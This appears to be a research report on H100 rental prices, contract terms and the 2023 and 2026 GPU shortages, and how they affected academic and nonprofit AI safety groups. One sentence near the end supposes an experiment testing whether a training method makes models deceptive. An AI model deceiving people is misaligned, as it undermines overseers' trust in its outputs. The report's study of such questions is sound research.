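The startups were signing for far more than 64 GPUs. The three-year contracts Pascal described were worth $10 million to $50 million and covered a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. At $1.89 an hour, one H100 costs about $49,700 over three years, so $50 million pays for only about 1,000 of them. The contracts for several thousand GPUs presumably either cost more than $50 million or included some A100s.

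Buyers with less money got similar terms. Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski, the founders who later secured 512 H100s to rent out, had first tried to rent a cluster for their own startup, which had raised less than $1 million. They told The Verge that they would have had to pay several million dollars up front for a long commitment, at more than double what it cost to run the chips. In the plan they published that July, Gajewski and Conrad (2023) wrote that startups had been getting "very small clusters on very long term contracts", after months of waiting. They were recruiting customers for an alternative, so they had reason to make the market sound bad. But The Verge's columnist, who had spent the week talking to AI labs, cloud providers and startups, also found that most providers required long and very expensive commitments up front.

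*Bay Bridge*, an announcement from SF Compute, the company the two founders built, states that anyone who wanted 1,024 networked H100s from another provider had to sign for at least a year, at about $25 million. It offers the same number for one month at about $2.5 million. That is about $2.80 per GPU-hour for the year and $3.35 for the month, so the short-term customer pays a fifth more per hour but a tenth as much in total.

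Few other providers wanted to make that trade, and SF Compute's explanation is persuasive. A cloud with long contracts can borrow on better terms. Its customers often pay in advance, so it also needs to borrow less. And if rental prices fall, the customer still pays the old price, so the cloud doesn't lose revenue. One-year prices did fall by about a third between late 2023 and late 2024.

Prepayment is less well documented than contract length. SF Compute mentions a down payment of a couple of months' rent, and the research firm SemiAnalysis collects contract prices that assume 25% is paid in advance. But by April 2024 Lambda offered one-, two- and three-year contracts with anything from 0% to 100% down, according to its *The fastest access to enterprise-grade cloud GPUs*, and customers could use the terms to lower their hourly price. The $1.89 rate still required a three-year contract,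 according to Lambda's *On-demand, datacenter-scale AI compute*, a price list from around the middle of that year.

Customers who paid in advance could still get their GPUs late. Conrad told The Verge that providers had delivered late to almost everyone he knew. Some buyers had started asking for photographs and serial numbers to check that their GPUs existed.

### What an H100 cost to rent

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* contains the longest public record of H100 rental prices. Its one-year prices are the middle half of the prices that cloud companies and their customers reported in surveys.

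| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
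| February 2026 | $2.83 | sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

*US dollars per GPU-hour. A dash means that SemiAnalysis gives no figure.*

The composite index is a weighted average across many kinds of seller, not an on-demand price. It counts the largest clouds most heavily and includes some contract prices. Sellers' prices varied widely in 2023. Lambda advertised a node at $2.59 per GPU-hour and CoreWeave charged $4.25. AWS charged about $98 an hour for eight H100s, or $12.25 each, according to *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. With a three-year commitment, the AWS price fell to about $43, or $5.40 each. The index figure of $6.62 is therefore a fair middle figure for someone renting without a contract, though possibly nobody paid that price.

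The cheapest GPUs were also the hardest to get. Goode's *NVIDIA A100 GPUs* compared eight clouds over three months around the start of 2024 and found that Lambda, the cheapest, had "practically 0 availability" of single A100s. Paperspace and Oblivus charged more and had them available over 98% of the time. Goode works for Shadeform, which sells access to many clouds through one account and benefits if customers believe they need to shop around. Still, one would expect customers to take the cheapest GPUs during a shortage and hold on to them. Goode put Lambda's prices 40–50% below what the rest of the market implied, and Lambda soon raised them.

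By October 2024 people were talking about a glut. Willison (2024) relayed the view of Eugene Cheah, the founder of an AI hosting company, that the market had gone from shortage at $8 an hour to oversupply at $2. The causes Cheah gave included customers reselling GPUs they had reserved. Latent Space, which published Cheah's article, later described a swing between $1 and $8. These figures probably mix two kinds of rental. The Verge had heard of AWS charging about $8 in August 2023, while $2 was the going rate for a one-year contract in late 2024. Comparing like with like gives a smaller but still large fall of about 40% in SemiAnalysis's composite index and a third for one-year contracts.

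### A six-week project on eight H100s

Suppose that a small safety group in late 2023 needed one node of eight H100s for six weeks:

8 GPUs × 24 hours × 42 days = 8,064 GPU-hours.

At the composite price of $6.62 this costs about $53,400. The alternative was a one-year contract at about $3 per GPU-hour, less than half the hourly price. But the group pays for the whole year:

8 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $3 = $210,240.

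Dividing that by the 8,064 hours of actual use gives $26 per GPU-hour.

| How the group rents | Listed price per GPU-hour | Total cost | Cost per GPU-hour used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda node on demand, if one is free | $2.59 | $20,900 | $2.59 |
| At the composite price | $6.62 | $53,400 | $6.62 |
| AWS node on demand, if one is free | $12.25 | $98,800 | $12.25 |
| One-year contract, 8 GPUs | $3.00 | $210,000 | $26 |
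| One-year contract, 64 GPUs | $3.00 | $1.68 million | $209 |
| Three-year contract, 64 GPUs | $1.89 | $3.18 million | $394 |

*The contract rows are illustrations. They assume that the group uses only 8,064 GPU-hours and cannot resell the rest.*

The one-year row for 64 GPUs combines a typical price with Lambda's minimum cluster size, though other clouds may have sold smaller clusters. The three-year row uses Lambda's price and minimum size, and the minimum term Lambda required for that price in 2024. A group might have had to buy one of these clusters if it needed two nodes with a fast network between them, but not if it needed only one node.

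The down payment alone could use up the budget. It is a quarter of $210,240, or $52,560, which is almost exactly what the whole project costs at the composite price.

At these prices, a one-year contract costs less than renting at $6.62 once a group uses the node for about 24 weeks of the year. Research rarely uses a node that steadily. A team runs a batch of experiments, spends weeks interpreting the results, and then wants many GPUs at once before a conference deadline. Gajewski and Conrad built their plan around this pattern. A startup that paid for 128 A100s over a month could instead use 512 for a week, and others would use the cluster the rest of the time. Similarly, eight six-week projects sharing one node would fill 48 weeks of a year's contract and cut the cost from $26 to about $3.26 per GPU-hour used, as long as the groups did not need the node at the same time.

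Delivery delays made the contracts even harder to use for groups on one-year grants. If a group's grant began in January and its node arrived four months later, a one-year contract would run until the following May, four months after the grant ended. The group would also have had no GPUs for the first third of the grant.

### Short bookings

In October 2023 AWS introduced Capacity Blocks (AWS, 2023), which came much closer to what such a group needed. A customer could book between one and 64 nodes of H100s for one to 14 days, up to eight weeks ahead, and pay only for the time booked. AWS acknowledged that customers on long contracts might commit to large amounts of GPU capacity and then leave it idle.

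Eric Jonas's 64 GPUs would have fitted into a one-day booking. The six-week project would have needed three 14-day bookings and might have had to stop between them. At first AWS offered Capacity Blocks in only one region, Ohio. In February 2024 it added a second region for H100s, along with bookings for A100 nodes (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances*, 2024). In November it let customers start almost immediately, extend a booking and reserve for up to six months, so one booking could cover the six-week project (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024).

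Every hour for a week, the analysis firm TechInsights checked which AI chips AWS customers could get without booking, and in which regions. Its undated report, *Cloud Accelerators Are Abundant; Just One GPU is in Scarce Supply*, found that most types were widely available but that customers who wanted H100s were likely to be frustrated, and advised them to reserve in advance. This is better evidence than the waitlist stories because it doesn't depend on who complained, though it covers only one cloud for one week. It suggests that a small group whose software ran on older chips could have avoided much of the trouble, at least at AWS.

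In July 2024, Lambda began renting networked clusters of 16 to 512 H100s for a minimum of two weeks, which filled the gap between one node and 64 GPUs. The smallest purchase, 16 GPUs for two weeks, was now 5,376 GPU-hours, about 1/300 of the total for 64 GPUs over three years.

By then the shortage had eased, so it is hard to say how much these products helped. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, partly credited Amazon's short bookings for the drop in demand and waiting times in early 2024. That is plausible, but cloud providers can also offer short bookings more easily once customers stop competing to sign long contracts.

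### The 2026 shortage

GPUs ran short again in early 2026, and clouds went back to favouring long contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts cost $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026. The previous October, when they were cheapest, the price had been $1.70, so it rose by about 38% in five months. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had some would not give it up. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s (a later version with more memory), half the providers it asked had no capacity left. Some of the largest specialised GPU clouds had stopped selling single nodes, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it benefits from interest in a tight market, but it also sees deals that outsiders do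 not.

For the smallest customers, this was in one way worse than 2023, when Lambda and a few others still rented out single GPUs and nodes. Although GPUs were "sold out", the MATS fellow who searched for H100s in early 2026 could often find one or two when a full node was unavailable. Prices were also lower than in 2023. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a year's contract for eight H100s cost about $165,000, compared with $210,000 in the earlier example.

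Posted prices gave almost no warning of the shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from December 2025 to March 2026, while on-demand GPUs became unavailable. The firm explains that clouds seldom change their on-demand prices, so a shortage first appears as a drop in available GPUs. A group that budgeted from a January price list would have had the right price but could not have rented the GPUs.

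Bookable capacity also became more expensive. Introl's *AWS Raises GPU Prices 15%* (2026) reports that in January AWS raised the price of a booked node of eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. Six weeks on such a node went from about $34,900 to $40,100. A group that can find six weeks to book still pays far less than it would for a year's contract.

Prices were still rising in the autumn, although measures of their level differ. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), of the South Korean news site iNews24, reported that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September on Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, 22% more than a month earlier. In mid-October, an index of transactions at specialised clouds stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $3.28 and $2.74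 figures may come from different indexes, and Ornn's price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days, so the difference does not show that prices fell. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported another weekly rise in H100 prices in late November.

List prices have also moved closer together since 2023. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from the GPU marketplace Akash, gives about $3.99 per GPU-hour for the type of H100 that Lambda rented at $2.59 in 2023. AWS's price fell from $12.25 to about $6.88, and AWS now rents H100s singly as well as in sets of eight. The same Amazon credits therefore buy nearly twice as many H100-hours as in 2023, if AWS has H100s available.

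## What the shortage did to academic and nonprofit safety groups

Few safety groups left records from 2023 of trying and failing to get GPUs. The first-hand accounts from that year mostly describe groups that were short of money. The other evidence is weaker, consisting of undated or later statements and inferences from the waitlists and contract terms that small customers faced.

### Scarcity and cost

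A group that can pay the going price for GPUs but can't get them in time has a scarcity problem, as distinct from a cost problem, where GPUs are available but the group can't afford them. Eric Jonas, the founder who needed 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, had a scarcity problem, because each run would have cost only about $920. A professor with a $20,000 grant and an AWS account had a cost problem, because a node of H100s cost about $98 an hour and would have used up the grant in eight and a half days.

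The problems of cost and scarcity overlap. If a cloud rents networked H100s only in sets of 64 and only by the year, a group that needs two nodes for a few weeks has to rent all 64 GPUs for a year, at about $1.68 million. The shortage also kept prices high. One-year H100 contracts became about a third cheaper between late 2023 and late 2024, so part of what looked like a cost problem in 2023 came from scarcity. As a rough test, if a modest grant solved a group's problem within a few weeks, the computing power was available to buy.

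Grants were also hard to get in 2023, which makes the effect of the GPU shortage difficult to isolate. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individual safety researchers, raised its standard for funding at the end of 2022, when money for such work became scarcer. It raised the standard several more times as its own cash ran low. *May 2023 to March 2024*, the fund's report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), dates the peak to around September 2023, when GPU waitlists were also long. The fund paid 141 grantees a total of $5.4 million, or about $38,000 each on average, while six weeks on one H100 node cost about $53,400 at the composite price. Some researchers who went without GPUs that autumn probably never joined a cloud provider's waitlist, because they had no grant to spend.

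### Accounts from 2023

The clearest account concerns Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who was supervising four projects by eleven outside collaborators, eight from MATS and three from universities. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a "regrantor" for Manifund, a funding platform that gives individuals a budget to grant as they see fit. In a comment on Manifund's *4 different projects*, he wrote that Perez had contacted him a couple of days earlier because the collaborators were "majorly bottlenecked on compute/API credits". Aschenbrenner funded them, then added $200,000 in October, when they had about six weeks of money left. The projects raised about $400,000 in all.

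Much of this work consisted of sending requests to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. One project examined whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produces its answer. A standard test is to insert mistakes at different points in the written reasoning, have the model continue from there, and check whether the final answer changes. Each question therefore takes many requests, and Perez's proposal listed compute as a significant bottleneck for the project. The problem was cost, and funding relieved it. Perez reported that by late October the first grant had helped two projects reach conference submission.

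GPU scarcity could still have affected API users indirectly. That August, *Inside the hunt for AI chips* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said limited compute would delay the wide release of a version of ChatGPT that could handle images. But Aschenbrenner was hoping to get more credits from OpenAI, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Perez described OpenAI refusing requests the group could pay for.

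The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent A100s for a first technical safety project, on whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. Clymer found that they often did not, and published the results in a paper. At the smaller clouds' prices in June 2023, $1,500 paid for between 640 and 1,360 GPU-hours, or three to seven days on a full node. The fund chose this grant as a highlight and warned that its highlights were probably unrepresentative, but the case suggests that a newcomer with very little money could rent A100s during the shortage.

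New organisations mostly asked for money to pay salaries. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, told donors on its Manifund page, *Apollo Research*, that it wanted to hire fairly soon and could have 15 to 30 people by the following June. Three regrantors gave it $310,000 in the summer of 2023. Manifund reported that one of them, Tristan Hume, liked its research areas partly because outsiders could make progress on them without "large amounts of compute". In the same weeks, Jesse Hoogland received $112,000 for a six-month study of how structure forms inside neural networks as they train, which grew into the nonprofit Timaeus.

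According to Manifund's 2026 review of its early grants, Apollo has grown from eight people to about forty, and Timaeus merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant. Manifund did not mention GPUs as an obstacle for either group. But it was picking out its successes to attract donors, so the review is poor evidence about groups that struggled.

The Decoder reported that when EleutherAI became a nonprofit in early 2023, it described its biggest obstacle as staff time, because contributors were doing their research on top of full-time jobs elsewhere. EleutherAI had more reason than most groups to worry about GPUs, since it trained large open models from scratch. The Decoder also listed two specialised GPU clouds, CoreWeave and Lambda, among EleutherAI's funders.

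A short search found no statement from 2023 in which FAR AI, Apollo, EleutherAI or MATS said it could not rent GPUs. FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, appears in the accounts by Manifund and by Zhang and colleagues only as the administrator of grants to other researchers. The search did not cover Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Timaeus's own use of compute or most university labs, and any of these groups could have had a harder time.

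### "Very cost prohibitive"

Steven Basart, the research and development lead at CAIS, told WEKA, a company that sells storage software to CAIS, that "doing work on AI safety has recently become very cost prohibitive." WEKA published the quotation in *Center for AI Safety*, a customer case study, and added its own claim that few researchers can build their own infrastructure.

The case study has no date, so "recently" might mean 2023 or later. It is also marketing for WEKA, and CAIS had its own interest in explaining why researchers needed the GPUs it lent out. But Basart helped run a cluster with more than 200 users and was well placed to know what they could pay for.

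WEKA put Basart's remark under a heading about GPU scarcity, but the passage is mainly about cost. It lists the expense and complexity of building a cluster, the campus space and power it requires, and the skills needed to run it. It doesn't mention waitlists. Basart proposed that researchers share one cluster so that each did not have to spend millions. The Center for AI Safety gives a similar explanation on its page about the cluster, saying that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced safety work because large models are expensive and cumbersome to run.

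These difficulties existed before the shortage. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, a forum post apparently from early 2022, describes safety groups outside industry as having "a hard time procuring compute". It attributes this to university rules on hiring, engineers' pay and purchasing, and to the inefficiency of running servers on a small scale. It asks whether researchers would want an organisation independent of universities to manage a cluster for them.

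The replies suggest that some compute was available at the time to people who could handle the paperwork. One commenter described a Google programme that gave researchers free use of its TPUs. Many could not accept because they still had to pay for other Google Cloud services, so a bill of less than $500 a month could keep someone from using more than $50,000 worth of compute. Another commenter offered alignment researchers some of EleutherAI's compute, with minimal bureaucracy.

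If the post does date from early 2022, the 2023 shortage can't have caused the problems the post describes, though it could have made them worse. A lab that needs months to get a purchase approved is at a disadvantage when suppliers favour whoever can commit first.

### How groups adapted

Evan Conrad, who was about to start renting out H100s, told The Verge in August 2023 that many scientific institutions would pause their research without a service like his. This was a prediction, and he had a commercial interest in making it. He did not name an institution that had paused.

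A better example of delay comes from 2025. Flavio du Pin Calmon's lab at Harvard was studying how to keep the step-by-step reasoning of open models in line with human values and safety standards. It needed several H100s at once, but too many people wanted to use the university's cluster. IBM provided two nodes through its cloud, and within a week the lab was running its models without waiting, according to IBM's *Accelerating AI safety research with a scalable cloud infrastructure*. IBM published the story to promote its cloud, but the delay is easy to believe. The scarcity was local, since IBM had GPUs to offer while the lab could not get enough time on Harvard's.

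Harvard was a wealthy university, and its Kempner Institute (2023), which studies natural and artificial intelligence, announced in October 2023 that it had bought 384 H100s. A rich institute could evidently buy chips during the shortage, but the purchase did not guarantee enough GPUs for every lab on campus.

Safety groups could also avoid the wait by using a smaller model. None of the accounts from 2023 describes a group doing this because it couldn't rent GPUs, but that is weak evidence that none did, since researchers seldom write about experiments they decided not to run. Interpretability researchers' preference for smaller models doesn't settle the question, because high prices could have caused it as easily as scarcity.

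Groups could also pay for API access to models that ran on someone else's hardware. Perez's collaborators relied on this, but there is no sign that they had wanted GPUs and settled for an API. One of their projects tested whether debates generated by GPT-4 could help Claude with tasks that were harder for it. They could not have run either model themselves, even on rented hardware, so the research required API access, and their bill was large.

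Some groups used donated computing. EleutherAI trained a 20-billion-parameter model on CoreWeave's GPUs before the shortage, and the AI company Stability AI later gave it some of its compute, according to Analytics India Magazine. EleutherAI also won time on a US government supercomputer through the INCITE programme. In response to the award, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, wrote that academics and nonprofits often found it very challenging to get so much compute. But in *Don't Panic!*, a talk about research without a big budget, she said the idea that they should leave large-scale modelling to companies was "deeply misguided".

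Biderman's two statements are consistent if large-scale compute was available mainly to groups that, like EleutherAI, knew where to ask and had results to show. EleutherAI still needed money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) describes Biderman seeking funds from major foundations as the costs of AI research rose sharply.

Donating GPU time cost cloud providers more in 2023, because they could have sold the same hours to paying customers. None of these accounts shows CoreWeave or Stability AI cutting back donations because of the shortage.

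Donated compute can run short as well. At one point CAIS stopped taking applications for its cluster, and it explained on the form that because capacity was limited, the application was primarily for professors (Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*). Other researchers could apply when it was open but had lower priority. This was harder on independent researchers, who were less likely than professors to have a university cluster to fall back on.

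People with the right contacts could try to borrow GPUs. The Deccan Herald reported that Jonas was asking for favours from friends at equipment vendors and at trading firms that might have spare ones. He had also considered using a friend's Bitcoin mining machine, but its chips weren't set up for AI work.

Researchers also asked funders for compute. David Krueger's alignment group at Cambridge received $200,000 in start-up funds for computing resources, according to ARM Fund's *Grants*. The fund lists the grant without a date among those made before its launch in December 2023, so it may well predate the shortage. The sum was about the price of one server with eight A100s. Around early 2024, Manifund listed a request for compute for four MATS scholars who wanted to scale up their work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, later became a regrantor and said he might fund, for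 example, a $5,000 compute top-up for a project with a conference deadline. Grants like these help researchers afford compute, but they help with scarcity only if the researchers can find GPUs to buy or rent.

The last option was to work with a company or join one. Calmon's lab got its GPUs through a partnership with IBM and kept its own research agenda. Linchuan Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers it had funded to work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. Zhang and colleagues do not say why these researchers joined. They might have wanted GPUs, but Anthropic could also offer a salary, experienced colleagues and models that outsiders could not examine. A permanent job may have been reason enough, since Apollo's founders had complained that talented safety researchers had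 to move from one short grant to the next.

A job at a company did not guarantee GPUs either. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled the promise. Jan Leike, the team's former leader, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work supported this account and told Fortune that the problem worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI had far more GPUs than any university, but its safety researchers ran short because the company gave the chips to other work.

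### Which research was most exposed

Groups with modest needs could often avoid the shortage. Some smaller clouds still rented single A100s, and one A100 was enough for interpretability work on a small model. A researcher who needed one GPU could also try several clouds, start the job at night or use an older chip. Groups that had to buy through a university purchasing office, or that held credits for one large cloud, had fewer of these options.

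Many safety groups needed little compute partly because they had planned their work that way. Hume counted low compute requirements in Apollo's favour, and other funders with limited money had the same reason to prefer cheap projects. This makes the lack of complaints from 2023 harder to interpret. A group that had built its research around small models and API access would have had little trouble getting what it needed, even if it would have chosen different research with more GPUs. High costs before 2023 could have shaped those plans as much as the shortage did.

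The research most exposed to the shortage needed more than one node, but much less than a company's training cluster, for only a few weeks. Examples include full fine-tuning, adversarial training or reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model, and training a medium-sized model from scratch to watch how its behaviour develops. These projects required a fast network between nodes, which Lambda sold only with 64 GPUs or more in 2023. A one-year contract for 64 H100s would have cost nearly a third of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in eleven months.

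A group with a project like this faced both scarcity and cost. It could wait, find a donor with a cluster or ask a company for help. If none of those worked, it had to change the project. The shortage therefore probably did the most damage to a fairly small part of safety research, but this is an inference from what cloud providers were selling. No group in the accounts above reported abandoning such a project in 2023.

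### The shortage of 2026

Money is less of a constraint in 2026 than it was in 2023. Manifund describes funding for AI safety as growing massively, expects much more from people who have made money at Anthropic and OpenAI, and worries that there are too few good projects to fund. Individual compute budgets have also grown. MATS offers technical fellows $16,000 a month for compute for winter 2027, enough to rent a full node of H100s for almost 24 days a month at the median price that clouds advertised in October 2026. At that price, Clymer's whole grant would have paid for about two days.

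In early 2026, a MATS fellow often could not rent eight H100s together. The programme was paying for compute, so money was not the obstacle. This kind of scarcity is difficult to document for safety groups in 2023. Using one or two GPUs kept smaller experiments going, but did not help with a model too large to fit on them.

This is one researcher's experience, and a group with reserved GPUs may have noticed nothing, but it suggests that cash grants for compute have become less dependable. A $5,000 top-up, like the one in Hobbhahn's example, would cover about a week on a full H100 node at October's price. Hobbhahn warned applicants that a decision might take around a week, so a researcher facing a deadline would have to find a free node almost immediately once the grant was approved.

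## Whether compute was the main limit on academic AI research

A GPU shortage does less harm to research if most groups mainly lack skilled people or usable data. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked US AI researchers which of these constraints held them back, and they cited talent and data more often than compute. CSET published a report on the survey in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper, describes the survey's methods and statistical tests.

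### Whom CSET asked

CSET collected 27,172 email addresses of people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at a US institution. Academics dominated that list, so it added 3,894 addresses of people in industry found through LinkedIn. It sent pilot versions of its survey to three random samples of 500 people in late spring 2022, then the main survey in June and a small follow-up in July. Respondents had to work on AI systems at least some of the time.

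The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. The 2023 report counts only the complete responses and refers to more than 400 researchers, while the 2024 paper includes the partial ones and refers to more than 500. CSET excluded another 47 responses that it received by circulating the survey through networks. According to *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's online repository, including them does not change the core results.

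Gelles and colleagues give no response rate. If CSET wrote to all 31,066 addresses on its list, the 533 responses make a rate of about 1.7%. People frustrated by a lack of GPUs had more reason than others to answer questions about compute. If they responded at a higher rate, the survey exaggerates the problem, but nobody knows how those who didn't respond would have answered.

### Talent, data and compute

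CSET asked respondents about the project they thought had contributed most to their field, how they would spend a larger budget, and what had driven progress in AI.

| Question | Talent | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| First priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 47% | 59% |
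| Strongly agree that it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 44% | 40% |

*In the last two rows, "talent" means more researchers in the field.*

The 90% figure is weak evidence of a talent shortage, since nearly all research needs skilled people whether or not they are hard to find. The budget question is better evidence, because respondents had to choose what they most wanted more of.

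CSET also asked how often, over the previous two years, people had rejected, revised or abandoned a project for lack of each resource. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. They revised projects for lack of compute about as often as for lack of researchers, but less often than for lack of data. Compute shortages seem to have affected how people carried out projects more than whether they pursued them. About 76% had revised a project at least "sometimes" because of insufficient compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

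Academics had spent less on compute than industry researchers, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that GPU-hours can hide a gap, because an hour on an old gaming card counts the same as an hour on an A100. They still preferred GPU-hours to dollars, partly because many academics use university machines at no extra cost to themselves. Academics were more likely to report that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the next decade. According to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the 2023 report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 35% of academics considered better computing a significant reason to move to industry, and 70% said the same of better pay.

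Gelles and colleagues name one exception, researchers who already used a lot of compute. They worried more about having enough and changed their plans more often for lack of it, and the academics among them were the most worried group in the survey. One explanation is that people who choose compute-heavy methods run into the limits of their hardware. These heavy users are a better comparison than the average respondent for a safety group that fine-tunes large models.

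### Projects that nobody proposed

The survey ended four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is evidence about the conditions in which the 2023 shortage began, not about the shortage's effects.

CSET's survey may understate how much compute limited research, even in 2022. In AIhub's 2024 interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, Gelles and Kinoshita suggest that academics without much compute "have already figured out how to work without it" by choosing subfields and projects that need less. One survey respondent had described doing this: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who gave up on training large models in 2019 would have had no rejected project to report in 2022. CSET also drew most of its list from leading journals and conferences, so it would have missed anyone who never published there for lack of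 GPUs.

This problem, often called survivorship bias, is serious, but it doesn't make the answers wrong. A researcher who has adapted to running small experiments may need a colleague more than another GPU. The harm is to the field, which learns less about questions that only large experiments can settle.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 people who worked on language processing. In that survey, 57.4% said a lack of compute had stopped them from running an important experiment in the previous year. Of the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry, apart from a few people with enormous resources. Fifteen respondents had access to about 86% of all the GPUs reported.

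The two surveys are compatible, because a lack of compute can hinder most researchers even if more compute isn't the first thing they would buy. Lee and colleagues' figures also show that going without GPUs was common well over a year before the shortage.

### Who trains the largest models

Surveys of typical researchers are a poor guide to the most expensive work. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked at which institutions had produced 650 notable models (highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task) and picked out the quarter that used the most compute for their period. Academic labs produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only industry researchers produced around 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released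 that year, industry labs built 16 on their own and academic institutions built one.

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. On average, teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams. This doesn't contradict CSET's finding on GPU-hours, because CSET counted hours, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues measured processing speed and used an average, which gives more weight to the few teams with very large clusters. They note that some industry teams had much the same resources as academics.

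Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the fall from 65% to 10% to funding, a lack of specialist engineers and companies' easier access to data centres, but also to academics' wider range of interests, many of which need little compute. The fall therefore doesn't mean that universities tried to train large models and failed. The 2023 shortage can't explain it, since the data end in 2022.

Across about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021, the share written only by academics tended to fall in topics where abstracts increasingly used words such as "GPU", "billion" and "expensive". Those words are a rough measure of how much compute the research used. Companies may also have moved into the most commercially promising topics and brought their GPUs with them, in which case a lack of compute did not drive academics out.

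### Studying models that companies built

Universities trained fewer of the largest models, but they increasingly studied the ones that companies released. Google published the language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 papers on BERT or closely related models at NeurIPS in 2019 and 65 in 2021, about 3% of that year's papers. The pattern continued with newer models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and found that researchers used Meta's Llama models most often.

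Besiroglu and colleagues argue that this dependence on industry weakens outside scrutiny. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold their models and stay quiet about flaws they find, while academics, especially those with tenure, can criticise a technology without risking their jobs. As evidence, they studied 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models and estimated that all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, which implies about 49% for all-industry teams. The sample is small, and releasing code is not the same as being open about risks, but the difference is in the direction they expected.

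For safety research, the argument is only partly convincing. A lab that could never train a 70-billion-parameter model can download Llama and examine its internals, so companies' releases have made some kinds of scrutiny much cheaper. But outsiders can't easily change how such a model is trained and see what difference it makes. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, an influential 2021 model, to its training objective, and it took three years for more controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a particular training method makes models deceptive faces the same difficulty, because the cleanest test is to train one model with the method and another without it.

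More GPUs would help with such experiments, but not with research that needs a closed model's weights. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend government-funded compute, with priority for work such as interpretability and safety, along with controlled access to companies' models and independent audits. The US pilot of such a compute scheme began with the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, according to CSET.

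### University GPUs since the shortage

By April 2024, when Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics, H100s had become easier to get, but only 10% of respondents had access to any. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waits of up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. Resources were uneven. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while a respondent in Switzerland was expecting a national programme with 10,000 H100s. The survey was too small to separate the effects of the shortage from those of tight budgets, and it has no earlier round to compare with.

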